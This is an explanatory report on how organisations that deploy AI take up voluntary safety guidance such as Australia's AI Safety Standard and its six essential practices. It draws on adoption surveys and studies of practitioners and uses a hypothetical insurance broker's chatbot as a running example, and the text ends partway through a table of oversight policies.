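# How organisations that deploy AI respond to non-binding safety guidance

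## What is non-binding AI guidance, and whom does it address?

Non-binding AI guidance is published advice on building or using artificial intelligence that carries no penalty of its own for ignoring it. Governments, regulators, standards bodies and trade associations all write it. Lawyers class it as soft law, a category that also includes principles, technical standards, voluntary codes and public commitments. Countries without a general AI statute have relied heavily on such guidance. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's briefing *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), the Australian government had until then relied mainly on existing technology-neutral laws and on voluntary documents from 2019, 2024 and 2025.

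### Developers and deployers

A developer builds an AI model or system and supplies it to others. A deployer uses an AI system, usually one that somebody else built, in its own work or services. One organisation may play both roles, and heavily customising a bought system may count as development, according to *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) from the National AI Centre, the part of Australia's industry department that advises businesses on AI.

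Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote its 2024 advice mainly for deployers because, according to its *Introduction to the standard*, they made up most of the businesses using AI and needed help most.

Deployers need guidance partly because an organisation that buys a finished AI system controls only some of what makes it safe. Instead of writing out the logic, as in ordinary software, an AI developer sets an objective, chooses data and lets a learning algorithm produce the model, so many of the possible faults are there before the buyer signs. The National AI Centre lists six attributes that raise or lower risk: technical architecture, purpose, context, data, level of autonomy and system design. The deployer chooses the purpose and context, how far to let the system run without a person watching, and which of its own documents to connect. It has to accept the architecture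 and training data as supplied, and often cannot inspect either. The developer, in turn, cannot test every use that buyers will think of. The centre accepts that no single organisation in the supply chain may have full knowledge or control.

A deployer can be held fully responsible for an AI system it only partly controls. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case that the department describes in *Applying and adopting the standard through examples*, an airline's website chatbot misdescribed its bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Because deployers carry this responsibility, much of the guidance for them concerns what to demand from suppliers.

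### Kinds of text, from weakest to strongest

With no penalty in play, "force" here means how much an outsider could hold an organisation to.

Principles are the least specific kind of non-binding guidance. Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles, published in 2019, include fairness, accountability, and reliability and safety. Few firms would reject these principles, and it would be hard to show that a firm had broken one.

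Guidance turns principles into tasks. The best-known example is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers setting an organisation's policies, roles and tolerance for risk. "Map" covers describing a system's purpose, its setting and the people it may affect. "Measure" covers testing and tracking, and "manage" covers ranking and treating risks and planning for incidents. NIST added a companion profile for generative AI in 2024. Organisations choose the parts that suit them, and NIST runs no certification scheme.

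Independent auditors can certify that an organisation meets certain management standards. One is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews an organisation uses to run and correct its AI work. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify in writing which ones it applies and which it omits. Certification usually lasts three years, with yearly visits from the auditor. It covers the management system, so a certified organisation's AI products may still perform badly.

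A code of practice sets out expected conduct in detail. Some codes are purely voluntary. Canada's government, for example, opened a code on advanced generative AI for signature in September 2023. Firms that sign it make a public promise, with separate undertakings for those that develop systems and those that manage their operation. Other codes count as evidence of compliance with a statute, as the EU's 2025 code for developers of general-purpose models does under the AI Act.

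This order is approximate, because in practice a certificate can constrain a firm more than a voluntary code does. A certified firm is audited every year, while a signatory to a code may have nobody checking its compliance. Any of these texts can also gain indirect legal effect when a statute, contract, regulator or court refers to it. For example, a customer that writes ISO/IEC 42001 into a purchase contract makes it binding on that supplier.

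### The Australian standard and its successor

The department published the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) on 5 September 2024. Its core was ten "guardrails", which the department's page *The 10 guardrails* sets out at length. In short, they were:

1. an accountability process, with an owner for AI use, a strategy and training
2. a process for finding and reducing risks
3. data governance, privacy and cybersecurity
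4. testing before launch and monitoring afterwards
5. human control, with the ability to intervene
6. telling people when AI makes a decision, talks to them or writes what they read
7. a way for affected people to challenge the outcome
8. openness with other organisations in the supply chain
9. records good enough for a third party to assess
10. engagement with the people whom the system affects

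The department stated explicitly that the standard created no new legal duties, but the text repeatedly uses the word "must". The landing page goes further, stating that businesses that comply with the standard "will also comply with international laws". This claim is too strong, because the standard draws on ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, neither of which is a law, and a voluntary text cannot determine a firm's duties under another country's laws.

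The wording makes more sense given that the government was also drafting mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings. The department closely aligned the first nine voluntary guardrails with the mandatory ones. Only the tenth differed, because the mandatory version proposed conformity assessments, which are formal checks that a system meets the rules. A deployer reading the standard in late 2024 thus had a reason to follow it regardless of its merits, since something similar might soon be law.

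That reason weakened within a year. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended against mandatory guardrails in an interim report, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*. The National AI Plan of December 2025 favoured voluntary guidance and targeted changes to existing law. The prime minister reversed direction in July 2026, when Albanese (2026), in *AI in Australia's interests*, promised mandatory "Australian Standards for AI", with a bill early in 2027. The details so far suggest that ordinary deployers are not the target. The September consultation paper, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Getting it right* (2026), deals with AI training and large data centres. The enforceable safety rules that the government confirmed in November are for frontier AI companies, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could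 be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. For a firm that only uses AI, most of the AI-specific advice is still voluntary.

On 21 October 2025 the National AI Centre replaced the standard's ten guardrails with six "essential practices" and widened the audience to include developers. During consultation, technical specialists said they valued the standard as a framework, but most industry respondents wanted something shorter and easier to act on, particularly for small firms.

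The centre responded with two versions. The longer, for governance professionals and technical experts, keeps the substance of the old standard, which had more than a hundred numbered actions. The shorter, *Foundations*, has 30 actions, only 13 of which the centre labels "getting started". The centre also provides a conversion table for firms whose paperwork follows the 2024 numbering, but some entries point to clauses, such as 3.5.2 and 4.6.1, that do not exist in the new document.

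### The six practices at an insurance broker

A hypothetical Australian insurance broker has 40 staff and a turnover of A$8 million. It arranges home, motor and small-business cover with several insurers. Customers ask the same questions all day, and many write in at night, so the operations manager buys a chatbot for the website from a software vendor. The vendor rents the underlying language model from a larger developer. Three organisations are therefore involved in every answer, but the broker has a contract only with the vendor. The main risk is that the chatbot confidently tells a customer her home policy covers flood when it covers only storm damage.

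The centre's first practice is to decide who is accountable. The short version of its *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) tells organisations to begin by putting one senior leader in charge of all AI use and writing an AI policy, for which the centre supplies a template. Later steps are to name a person responsible for each system, train those people and agree with suppliers on who is responsible for what. At the broker, a director is accountable for all AI use and the operations manager for the chatbot. Settling the supplier's responsibilities is harder, because someone has to read the contract terms and find out who corrects a wrong answer about flood cover, and how fast.

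Understanding impacts comes next. The deployer should work out which groups the system may affect, especially vulnerable people, and give those affected a way to report problems and challenge outcomes. The broker would think about customers who speak little English, or who have just lost a house and will not read a disclaimer. It would put a phone number in the chat window and decide in advance what it will do for someone who relied on a wrong answer.

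The only starting action for measuring and managing risks is a screening process that flags the uses needing closer attention. Risk assessments for each use, proportionate controls and a routine for investigating incidents come later. The centre gives the example of a chatbot, which is low risk if it answers simple questions during business hours, when staff can monitor it. The risk grows if it runs around the clock, unsupervised, on harder questions. The broker bought its chatbot for night-time enquiries, which is the riskier use. It could limit the chatbot to claim forms and office hours, and pass questions about policy wording to a person in the morning.

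Sharing essential information means keeping a register of every AI system in the organisation and telling people when they are dealing with one. Labelling the chat window is easy, but the register takes more effort because the centre wants it to include AI embedded in other products, and the broker may not know that its customer database now has a feature that scores sales leads.

Testing and monitoring has the most starting actions, with four. The deployer should ask the supplier for proof of proper testing, test the system itself for the intended use, watch it after launch, and extend its data and security practices to cover it. The vendor's test results may well be good, but they will cover the chatbot in general and not the broker's own policies. The broker therefore has to write its own questions, with answers checked by an experienced member of staff, and rerun them whenever the vendor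 changes the model. More advanced steps are independent testing and deliberate attempts to break the system.

The last practice is to maintain human control. A person should oversee the system as closely as the stakes require, and be able to pause it, override it or shut it down. Later, the deployer should train the overseers and keep another way to do critical work. For the broker, this means an off switch that staff on duty can find and a phone line that still works when the system is off.

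Ordinary law still applies alongside the guidance. Rules against misleading conduct bind the broker whether or not its staff have read the guidance. A new duty also starts on 10 December 2026 for organisations under the Privacy Act, which include businesses of the broker's size. According to another law firm's briefing, Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*, privacy policies must then disclose the use of personal information in computer programs that make decisions likely to significantly affect a person's rights or interests, or that bear substantially and directly on such decisions. The duty does not cover a chatbot that explains claim forms, but it probably covers one that sorts claims for payment. Human review of that chatbot's output would not change this, according to the reading of the privacy regulator's guidance in Neely (2026), *Australia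 is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*.

The department wrote a similar story for the 2024 standard, about a 50-person retailer called NewCo. Without the standard, NewCo launches a chatbot within a week, and the chatbot offers unauthorised discounts only to customers who give their gender as male. With the standard, the head of sales tests the chatbot first, finds the bias and keeps the system for internal use, where it helps staff look up documents. The department invented both outcomes, so the story illustrates the advice but is not evidence that it works. The story does show a drawback of following the standard, because NewCo gives up the public chatbot it set out to buy.

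### Five stages between publication and effect

Several steps separate a government publishing guidance from a customer avoiding harm, and people often mistake evidence about one step for evidence about another.

| Stage | What it means | At the broker |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Someone with influence knows that the guidance exists | The operations manager has heard of the six practices |
| Interpretation | Staff decide what the words require of them | She takes "test before you deploy" to mean a checked list of questions, or an hour with the vendor's demonstration |
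| Stated adoption | The organisation says that it follows the guidance | The director ticks "yes" on an insurer's questionnaire |
| Implementation | Staff carry out the practices | Someone reads chat transcripts every week and corrects what is wrong |
| Effect on harm | People suffer less harm than they otherwise would | Fewer customers believe they have cover that they lack |

Uptake is the share of the intended audience that has reached stated adoption. It can be much higher than the share that has implemented the guidance. If the broker pastes the template policy into its staff handbook and does nothing more, that is symbolic compliance, a visible structure that signals good conduct but changes little. Decoupling is the lasting gap that results between formal policy and what staff do. The term also covers cases where staff do everything the policy requires but customers are no safer.

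Even if firms that adopt guidance cause less harm, the guidance may not be the reason. Careful firms may be the most likely to adopt it, and they would have had fewer accidents anyway. This is called a selection effect.

Organisations also do not always go through the stages in order, since many meet the guidance through an intermediary, such as a trainer, consultant, auditor, insurer or software vendor that explains, sells, certifies or checks it. If the vendor ships its chat window with an "AI assistant" label already switched on, the broker has carried out part of the fourth practice without having heard of it.

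## How many deployers know the guidance and say they follow it?

For its *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), the market research firm Fifth Quadrant asked managers at 418 Australian organisations which AI standards and guidelines they had in place. A third named the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which the government had published seven months earlier. Around the same time, interviewers working for the British government spoke to 100 businesses and found that very few had any internal rules on using AI responsibly. Most of the gap between these findings comes from whom the researchers asked and how little a respondent had to have done to answer yes.

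### The Australian index

The firm recruited respondents from an online panel of business people who had agreed to take surveys. They completed a 15-minute questionnaire between 2 April and 5 May 2025. Each had to have significant influence over AI strategy at an organisation with at least 20 employees that was using or introducing AI. The industry department, which issued the standard, also sponsored the survey of its uptake, through the National AI Centre.

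Respondents saw a list and said which items their organisation did "currently have in place". They could tick several.

| Standard or guideline | Share of the 418 saying it is in place |
|---|---|
| Australia's AI Ethics Principles | 46% |
| The organisation's own standards or guidelines | 43% |
| ISO's AI management system standard | 36% |
| Voluntary AI Safety Standard | 33% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 17% |
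| EU ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI | 11% |
| None | 6% |

Altogether, 94% ticked at least one item. This includes organisations whose only guideline is one they wrote themselves, which could be a page on the staff intranet.

The question was about adoption, so it measures awareness only indirectly. An organisation cannot adopt a standard nobody there has heard of, so at face value at least a third of these organisations knew of the standard. But people tend to think they recognise plausible official names on a list. Survey designers sometimes add an invented item to catch this, and Fifth Quadrant's published list has none.

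Fifth Quadrant also gives each organisation a score out of 100 for its AI governance. Respondents go through 45 practices, which the firm has matched to the standard's ten guardrails. A practice already implemented earns two points, a planned one earns one point, and anything else earns nothing. The practices fall into five groups of different sizes, and the firm rescales each group to a maximum of 20. In a group of *n* practices, an organisation that has implemented *a* of them and plans *b* more therefore scores

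20 × (2*a* + *b*) / 2*n*

and the total is the sum over the five groups. Under this formula, an organisation that has implemented none of the 45 practices but plans all of them scores exactly 50. That puts it in the band the firm calls "Implementing", which runs from 50 to 69. The rescaling also makes practices in small groups count for more. Each of the six practices on explaining and contesting AI decisions is worth 3.3 points, against 1.5 for each of the 13 on accountability and oversight.

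The average score was 43 in 2025, down from 44 a year earlier. The one-point fall means little, because each wave covered only about 415 organisations and the firm revised some of the questions in between. The share of organisations with less than four years' experience of AI also grew, and these averaged 42, compared with 54 for longer-standing users. The average could therefore have stayed flat while individual organisations improved.

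### What "in place" seems to mean

The score is more useful as a check on the 33%. Among organisations scoring below 25, 14% said the Voluntary AI Safety Standard was in place, compared with 26% of those scoring 25 to 49, 43% of those scoring 50 to 69 and 64% of those scoring 70 or more. Multiplying these shares by the number of organisations in each band gives about 136 that claimed the standard. About 62 of them (46%) scored below 50, less than half the available points, even though the scale gives credit for good intentions.

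Organisations in the lowest band had implemented four or five of the 45 practices on average, yet one in seven said the standard was in place. Some had presumably only just started implementing it. Others may have counted having a copy of the standard as having it in place.

At the other end, 32 organisations (8% of the sample) both named the standard and scored 70 or more. Organisations in that score band had implemented 32 or 33 practices on average. The 8% figure is a better guess than 33% for the share that had the standard in place in any demanding sense, though it still relies on self-reports.

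The answers about ISO fit the same pattern. About 16 months after ISO published its AI management system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, some 150 of the 418 organisations said they had it in place. It seems unlikely that more than a third of these organisations were already running the internal audits that the standard requires. It is more plausible that a third had a manager who had read it or borrowed from it. The question did not distinguish between the two, or mention certification.

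### The British surveys

*AI Adoption Research*, commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), surveyed a much wider group. Between 12 February and 2 May 2025, interviewers telephoned private businesses with at least five employees, whether or not they used AI. They completed 3,500 interviews, each with the person responsible for technology, and the results were weighted to match the real mix of business sizes and sectors.

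The interviewers also opened by talking about advances in technology generally rather than AI, because in early tests some businesses that didn't use AI had felt the survey was not for them. Only 9% of the businesses they called gave an interview, but the neutral introduction should at least have kept AI enthusiasts from dominating the sample.

16% of businesses used AI, and another 5% planned to. Of those using AI, 84% reported at least some human checking of its output, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported none.

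The researchers then held longer conversations with 100 of the businesses. Very few had guidelines or policies on using AI responsibly or ethically. Some were writing them, but most had no plans to. These findings don't show how common such policies are among deployers, because the researchers deliberately included businesses that did not use AI and so had little to write a policy about.

The conversations also suggest that awareness was low. Many interviewees, particularly at smaller businesses, wanted guidance on topics such as ethical use and safe data protection, even though the UK's data protection regulator had published guidance on AI and data protection in 2020. These interviewees either hadn't come across it or had found that it didn't answer their questions.

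Checking AI output can be common even where written policies are rare. A shop owner who reads an AI-drafted email before sending it is checking the output, and needs no policy to do so. A survey question about adopting guidance would miss this business, even though it follows part of the guidance by habit. Counting adopters can therefore understate good practice in small firms, as well as overstate it in large ones.

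A second wave followed a year later. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) drew on 3,503 telephone interviews between 7 January and 21 April 2026, followed by 50 in-depth interviews. Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that AI use had doubled to 32%. The share of businesses that called AI irrelevant to them fell from 51% to 38%.

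If the number of firms using AI doubles in a year while the number following a piece of guidance stays the same, the uptake rate halves. The number following it must also double to keep the rate steady, and the new users are the least experienced. Many of them also have little reason to prioritise guidance, since only 14% of businesses in the 2026 survey rated their AI tools as highly or critically important to their operations.

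### Why the figures are so far apart

Survey results differ widely even on how many firms use AI at all. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) put the share at 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees in June 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used it, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia. Its figure for the UK alone was 71%, twice the official one. ONS attributes such gaps partly to the respondent's viewpoint, because an executive thinking about the whole firm will count any AI anywhere in it. Differences in firm size also play a part. Survey method could easily have as large an effect on answers to a vaguer question, such as whether a standard is "in place".

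The Australian sample excluded organisations with no plans to use AI. That is right for a study of deployers, but it means the 33% does not describe Australian business as a whole. As a rough illustration, if 35% of firms used AI and a third of those had adopted a standard, adopters would make up about 12% of all firms.

Requiring an AI decision-maker probably mattered more. At many small firms, staff use a chatbot but nobody is in charge of AI, so nobody would qualify for the panel. These firms are also the least likely to have a standard. The organisations in the panel were unusually committed to AI. Of these, 42% used it broadly across the business, and 90% of those already using it had an AI strategy tied to their business strategy. In the ONS survey, only 10% of AI-using businesses said they used it extensively. The surveys differ in country, year and wording, but probably not by enough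 to explain a fourfold gap.

Firm size explains less of the difference between the Australian and British figures than one might expect. Organisations with 250 or more staff made up 54% of the Australian sample, whereas in the UK they are about 2% of businesses with five or more. But the smaller Australian organisations also differed from the British ones. Of those with 20 to 99 staff, 42% said they had developed best-practice guidelines for AI, while the British interviewers met very few businesses with any guidelines, even though 41 of their 100 interviewees came from businesses with 50 or more staff. That leaves the panel, the AI decision-maker requirement and the wording to explain most of the difference.

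### Size and sector

Larger organisations are more likely both to use AI and to govern it. ONS found that 28% of UK businesses with fewer than ten employees used AI, compared with 49% of those with 250 or more. In the DSIT interviews, larger businesses were more likely to have an AI policy or to be writing one. Fifth Quadrant does not report uptake of the voluntary standard by size, but its scores, which track the standard's guardrails, are higher for organisations with more staff.

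| Employees | Average score | Share scoring 70 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20–99 | 40 | 9% |
| 100–249 | 41 | 7% |
| 250–999 | 45 | 9% |
| 1,000 or more | 47 | 21% |

The average score rises gradually with organisation size, but the share of high scorers changes little below a thousand staff, then more than doubles. A plausible reason is that very large organisations already employ risk, legal and compliance staff who can take on AI as well. A firm like the 40-person insurance broker would have to give the work to someone who already has another job.

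AI use varies more by sector than governance does. In June 2026, 58% of UK information and communication businesses used AI, against 13% in construction. In the government's 2026 survey, as Ingham reports, the figures were 61% in information and communication, 45% in real estate, and 39% in both finance and business services. These sector comparisons come from an analysis by Dwelly, a lettings group that is building AI for property management.

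Governance scores in Australia vary much less between sectors. Retail, media and telecommunications, and financial services did best, but no sector averaged more than 47. Transport and logistics came last at 38. The sample included only 39 transport organisations and 28 construction firms, so a few unusual respondents could change the ranking.

### One person answering for a whole organisation

All of these surveys rely on self-report, and in the business surveys one person, who may not know the answers, usually responds for the whole organisation. ONS found that larger businesses were much more likely to be unsure how extensively they used AI or how many of their staff used it. It also found that 55% of workers used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses reported using it. Part of that gap is probably shadow AI, meaning staff use of tools that their managers haven't approved or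 don't know about. DSIT says its own survey could not detect this. A manager who reports that a standard is in place can therefore answer only for the systems they know about.

Respondents to the Australian survey could also say yes without uploading a policy or naming the person accountable for AI, and those whose job is AI strategy have an obvious reason to present that strategy well. Both push reported uptake upwards. Some managers probably undersell their work, but they are likely outnumbered by those who oversell it.

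Workers give a less favourable account. The compliance-training company Skillcast found that 48% of respondents to its UK workplace survey either had no clear, accessible AI usage policy at work or did not know of one. The question combines firms with no policy and firms whose policy never reached the staff. The distinction makes little difference to a customer, because employees can't follow a policy they don't know about. Fewer than 2% said their employer banned AI, so staff in most workplaces could use it whether or not they had rules for it.

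Skillcast sells a remedy for the problem it measured, and so does BSI, the British standards body, which certifies AI management systems. BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) reports that only 38% of organisations have an AI governance programme. Earlier BSI research found that the share of organisations using voluntary codes had risen from 19% to 34% within a year. Both figures help to sell certificates, because a low one suggests a gap that customers should fill and a fast-rising one suggests that competitors are already filling it. The numbers may still be right, but "governance programme" is as vague as "in place", and the 15-point rise could just as easily reflect a change in who answered, or in what they counted as using a code, as a change in what firms did.

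## How do deployers read the guidance?

A manager who has found the guidance still has to work out what it means for her firm. The wording helps only a little, because the same text has to cover both hospitals and hairdressers. Terms such as "safe", "stakeholder" and "human control" describe an aim without specifying actions, so she usually chooses actions from what her firm already does.

Suppose the managing director of the 40-person insurance broker forwards the National AI Centre's guidance to the office and asks someone to make sure the firm is using AI safely. Nobody there has a job dedicated to AI, so the request goes to whoever does the most closely related work. An IT contractor would check passwords and ask where the chatbot stores customer data. A compliance manager would write a policy and have staff sign it. A senior broker who deals with complaints would worry about the chatbot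 giving wrong answers on flood cover. Each would do competent work on part of the subject and could honestly report the job finished. An outside adviser would likewise follow the habits of their own profession.

Larger firms also treat AI as a matter of privacy and governance. Industry interviewees in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) described companies setting up AI teams or councils after the fact to handle both.

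A reader's idea of AI determines which software she applies the guidance to. Someone who thinks of AI as ChatGPT will work through the six practices for the chatbot and skip the customer database that scores sales leads.

### What British firms meant by "safe" AI

In the 100 interviews that DSIT commissioned in 2025, researchers asked businesses to define "safe" AI use. Many talked about security, usually meaning data protection, though some in construction and manufacturing meant physical safety. Others said safe use had to comply with regulation. Most said it needed human oversight, and one small services firm defined safety as "consistent monitoring of outputs".

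Firms already have people who look after customer data, keep the site safe and read documents before they go out. The Australian practices also cover telling people that they are dealing with AI and giving them a way to challenge a decision, neither of which appears in DSIT's account of what "safe" meant. "Ethical" had a narrow meaning too. Interviewees who raised ethical concerns talked mostly about job losses and the loss of human contact, although one small retailer wondered about bias in hiring. A manager who takes ethics to mean job losses could read Australia's AI Ethics Principles and reasonably conclude that they have little to do with a website chatbot.

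Answers also varied with size. Large businesses tended to name data security as their main concern, and smaller ones the accuracy of AI output. This is probably because a large business has a security team, while in a very small one the person who uses the tool also sees its mistakes. The researchers had asked for whoever was responsible for technology, which may have tilted the answers towards security, whereas a personnel manager might have talked about recruitment.

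"Human oversight" covered very different arrangements. Most businesses said that someone always reviewed AI output, but the reviewer was usually the person who had used the tool. Only a few had a set procedure, typically a checklist. One large industrial business, which used ChatGPT mainly to save time, told the interviewers, "There is no oversight required." On building sites and in factories, most AI-powered machinery needed a person to authorise its actions.

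The researchers also asked about five types of AI, and even businesses already using AI often couldn't say which type their tools belonged to. Very few interviewees could define agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks and take decisions by themselves. The interviews were in spring 2025, and understanding has probably improved since. But the National AI Centre tells firms to match their oversight to how much autonomy a system has, and a manager can't do that without knowing whether the system only drafts text or also acts on it.

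Some businesses wanted no further guidance. Many others did, and they commonly asked for a list of approved, reputable AI tools and for advice specific to their sector. Both would leave readers less to interpret, but a tool's approval often wouldn't show whether a particular use of it is safe. As the National AI Centre points out, the same tool carries different risks when it drafts marketing emails and when it assesses job applicants. The broker could buy an approved chatbot and still misinform customers about floods. Without a list, some interviewees trusted well-known suppliers more than others. Sector advice looks more useful, because a page for insurance brokers could list the twenty questions about cover that a chatbot must get right, which no general document can do.

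### Two meanings of "stakeholder"

Guidance is especially easy to misunderstand when it recommends a practice with the same name as one the firm already has. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) examines one such case, the practice of consulting people with an interest in a system and using what they say.

Researchers collected 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and civil society groups, and left out anything written by companies. They then coded the reasons each organisation gave for involving stakeholders.

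| Reason for involving stakeholders | Organisations giving it (of 29) |
|---|---|
| To shift decision-making power towards affected people | 26 |
| To understand the setting in which the system will work | 26 |
| To anticipate risks | 22 |
| To increase public understanding and trust | 16 |
| To let outsiders scrutinise and monitor the system | 15 |

The researchers also surveyed 130 people who worked on AI systems, asking most questions about one specific system, and interviewed ten of them. These practitioners involved stakeholders, but for other reasons. The most common reasons were to understand people's needs (58%), understand their concerns (52%) and make the system easier to use (48%). Only 11% wanted to give the people affected a say.

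Teams chose whom to consult based on these aims. They involved typical end users more often than any other outside group (58%). While 28% of respondents said their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public. Another 32% said it affected people who didn't use it, and 11% had involved any of them. Expecting a system to affect a group made no detectable difference to whether the team consulted that group, although a survey of 130 people could easily miss a small effect.

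Software teams have consulted customers for decades, usually through agile development, which builds a product in short rounds with customer feedback, and user-centred design, which tests it on the people who will use it. Both aim at a product that sells and works well. A developer who reads "involve your stakeholders" can therefore believe that her team already does so. But most of the interviewees consulted outsiders only once there was something to show, which let them influence details such as a button but not the decision to build the system. None had worked out a system's purpose together with its users or others it would affect.

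Eight of the ten interviewees said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with the company's commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. One had reported serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management would act only "when it's bad press". Legal requirements had more influence. The 28% of survey respondents who involved stakeholders to meet legal requirements ranked that reason second in importance among those they had chosen.

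The study shows that practice differs from the guidance, but not how often misreading is the cause, because the researchers did not trace how any firm had read a particular document. Some firms may have understood the advice and chosen not to follow it. The gap is probably wider outside the sample, since Kallina and colleagues mentioned stakeholder involvement when recruiting, which attracted people who cared about it.

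These practitioners built AI systems, whereas a deployer comes in later, when most design decisions are already made. The broker can't change the purpose of the underlying model, but it can ask people whether they want a chatbot before buying one. The Australian text tells firms to engage stakeholders early and throughout, "especially your staff and customers", whom a business would consult anyway. This makes it easy for the broker to consult no one else. A driver whose car was hit by one of the broker's customers is neither staff nor a customer, though the chatbot may be explaining to that customer how the claim works. Under the same practice, the firm should assess the effects on vulnerable groups, but it could do that without speaking to any of them.

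### Requirements that seem to help nobody

Staff in the same firm may take some requirements seriously and treat others as paperwork. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, observed this in November 2025 at an AI startup that makes training and support software for industry. Its products fell outside the EU AI Act's "high-risk" category, which carries the heaviest duties, but its leaders had decided to prepare anyway. For staff, most of the requirements were therefore much like voluntary guidance.

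Jarvers, who was also the company's AI governance officer, had condensed parts of the Act into 14 requirements. Eight employees, seven of them engineers or developers, spent 90 minutes on these requirements. In small groups, they wrote down what they already did about each one and what more they could do. Then, as one group, they placed the proposals on a grid of impact against effort.

The team readily accepted some of the rules. The Act requires automatic logs, which the engineers already wanted because customers' descriptions of errors were often incomplete, so the team set up one tool for both purposes. The product already met other requirements. Its labels, icons and opening messages told users that they were dealing with AI, so the team only had to document this.

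The developers rated technical documentation lowest, calling its value beyond compliance "negligible". They felt much the same about formal risk management, because they already found and fixed risks while debugging and reviewing code, and thought the official process served auditors. Both fell in the high-effort, low-impact corner of the grid, which the researchers labelled "Money Pit".

Data governance ended up there too, partly because nobody could tell what it required. The company built on other firms' models and trained none of its own, while the Act's rules cover many kinds of AI. One participant complained that the requirements "could mean everything and nothing", even after the governance officer had simplified them. Deployers are likely to face this problem more often than developers, since they build even less of the system themselves.

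The employees in effect asked who benefits from each requirement, and put their effort into the ones that helped users or themselves. The question is sensible, but it leads them to undervalue records. If the broker keeps no transcripts, a customer whom the chatbot wrongly told that she had flood cover will struggle to prove what it said. The staff who have to file the transcripts, however, see them as material for an auditor. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos suggest that the way documentation is presented matters, because the participants engaged with it as a way to understand and improve their system, but lost interest when its purpose was to let outsiders check them.

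The startup already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so it could truthfully have told a survey that the standard was in place. Yet one developer said after the workshop that they hadn't realised how much the law overlapped with the team's interests, and another had begun to see governance as less of a "necessary evil". These changes may not last. The researchers followed the work for only eight weeks at a single company, participants spoke in front of a colleague whose job was governance, and seven of the eight still agreed that governance competed with product quality for time and money.

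### Awareness has grown, mostly where law came first

If people read the guidance poorly mainly because the subject is unfamiliar, they should read it better as they hear more about it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the industry's term for fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related concerns.

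Awareness of responsible AI grew. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no such issues. In later studies, even people without responsible-AI duties could explain why the subject mattered. Most comparisons over time involve different samples, so part of the change may come from who took part. Stronger evidence comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 and found that they saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

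What people had heard of depended on where they worked. In the United States and the UK, they often first met the subject through company policies and public debate. European practitioners tended to trace it to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Australians pointed to the AI Ethics Principles of 2019, which had drawn their attention to fairness, transparency and people's ability to contest decisions, even though the principles are general and nobody enforces them.

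Practitioners ranked privacy as their top concern in all four surveys in the review that compared concerns, but the surveys disagreed about nearly all the lower rankings. Deng and colleagues attribute privacy's position to privacy law. Privacy law would also help explain why British businesses associated "safe" with data protection, since they had spent years complying with the GDPR before receiving any advice on AI. Frequent news of data breaches may have had a similar effect.

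Knowing about the guidance did not make it easier to apply. More than 100 of the 161 studies reported that policies, guidelines or tools were too general for real projects, and this complaint still appeared in papers from 2024 and 2025. One survey of over 1,000 senior executives found that organisations struggled to use the guidelines published by big technology companies because these did not correspond to particular stages of their work. Some practitioners did better by rewriting the guidance. In one study, data scientists and product managers changed the items on a fairness checklist and built them into their existing tools. Such rewriting takes time and some expertise, and more than 120 studies found that even people assigned to responsible-AI work often lacked training for that work.

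The review is a better guide to developers than to deployers. It covers people in industry who work on AI, mostly engineers, designers and responsible-AI specialists. Procurement, legal and compliance staff, who would probably receive the guidance at a firm that buys its AI, appear much less often. Most of the studies concern older predictive systems, whereas 85% of the British businesses using AI in 2025 used tools that process or generate text. Only nine studies included participants from Asia. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants each, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. People who agree to be interviewed about responsible AI are probably keener on it than their colleagues.

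### Three readings of "maintain human control"

The broker's operations manager reaches the last of the six practices, "Maintain human control". The short version of the guidance recommends an off switch and oversight that fits the stakes, such as automated monitoring for low-stakes uses and mandatory human review for high-stakes decisions. She could use this text to justify at least three policies.

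A deployer whose chatbot explains insurance policies but decides nothing could call it low-stakes and install an off switch and automatic alerts. She could instead have someone read the transcripts the next working day and phone any customer who received a wrong answer. Or she could require a member of staff to approve every answer about cover before the customer sees it, if she thinks an uninsured house is about as high as the stakes get in insurance.

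Invented but plausible numbers can illustrate the errors and staff time each policy would involve. Suppose the chatbot answers 20 questions about cover a day and gets 2% wrong, which makes 146 wrong answers out of 7,300 a year. Suppose too that a person needs three minutes to check an answer and catches 80% of errors.

| Policy | Staff time a week | Effect on service | Wrong answers in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
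| Off switch and alerts | About 1 hour | None | All 146 reach customers, but staff can stop a fault that keeps recurring |
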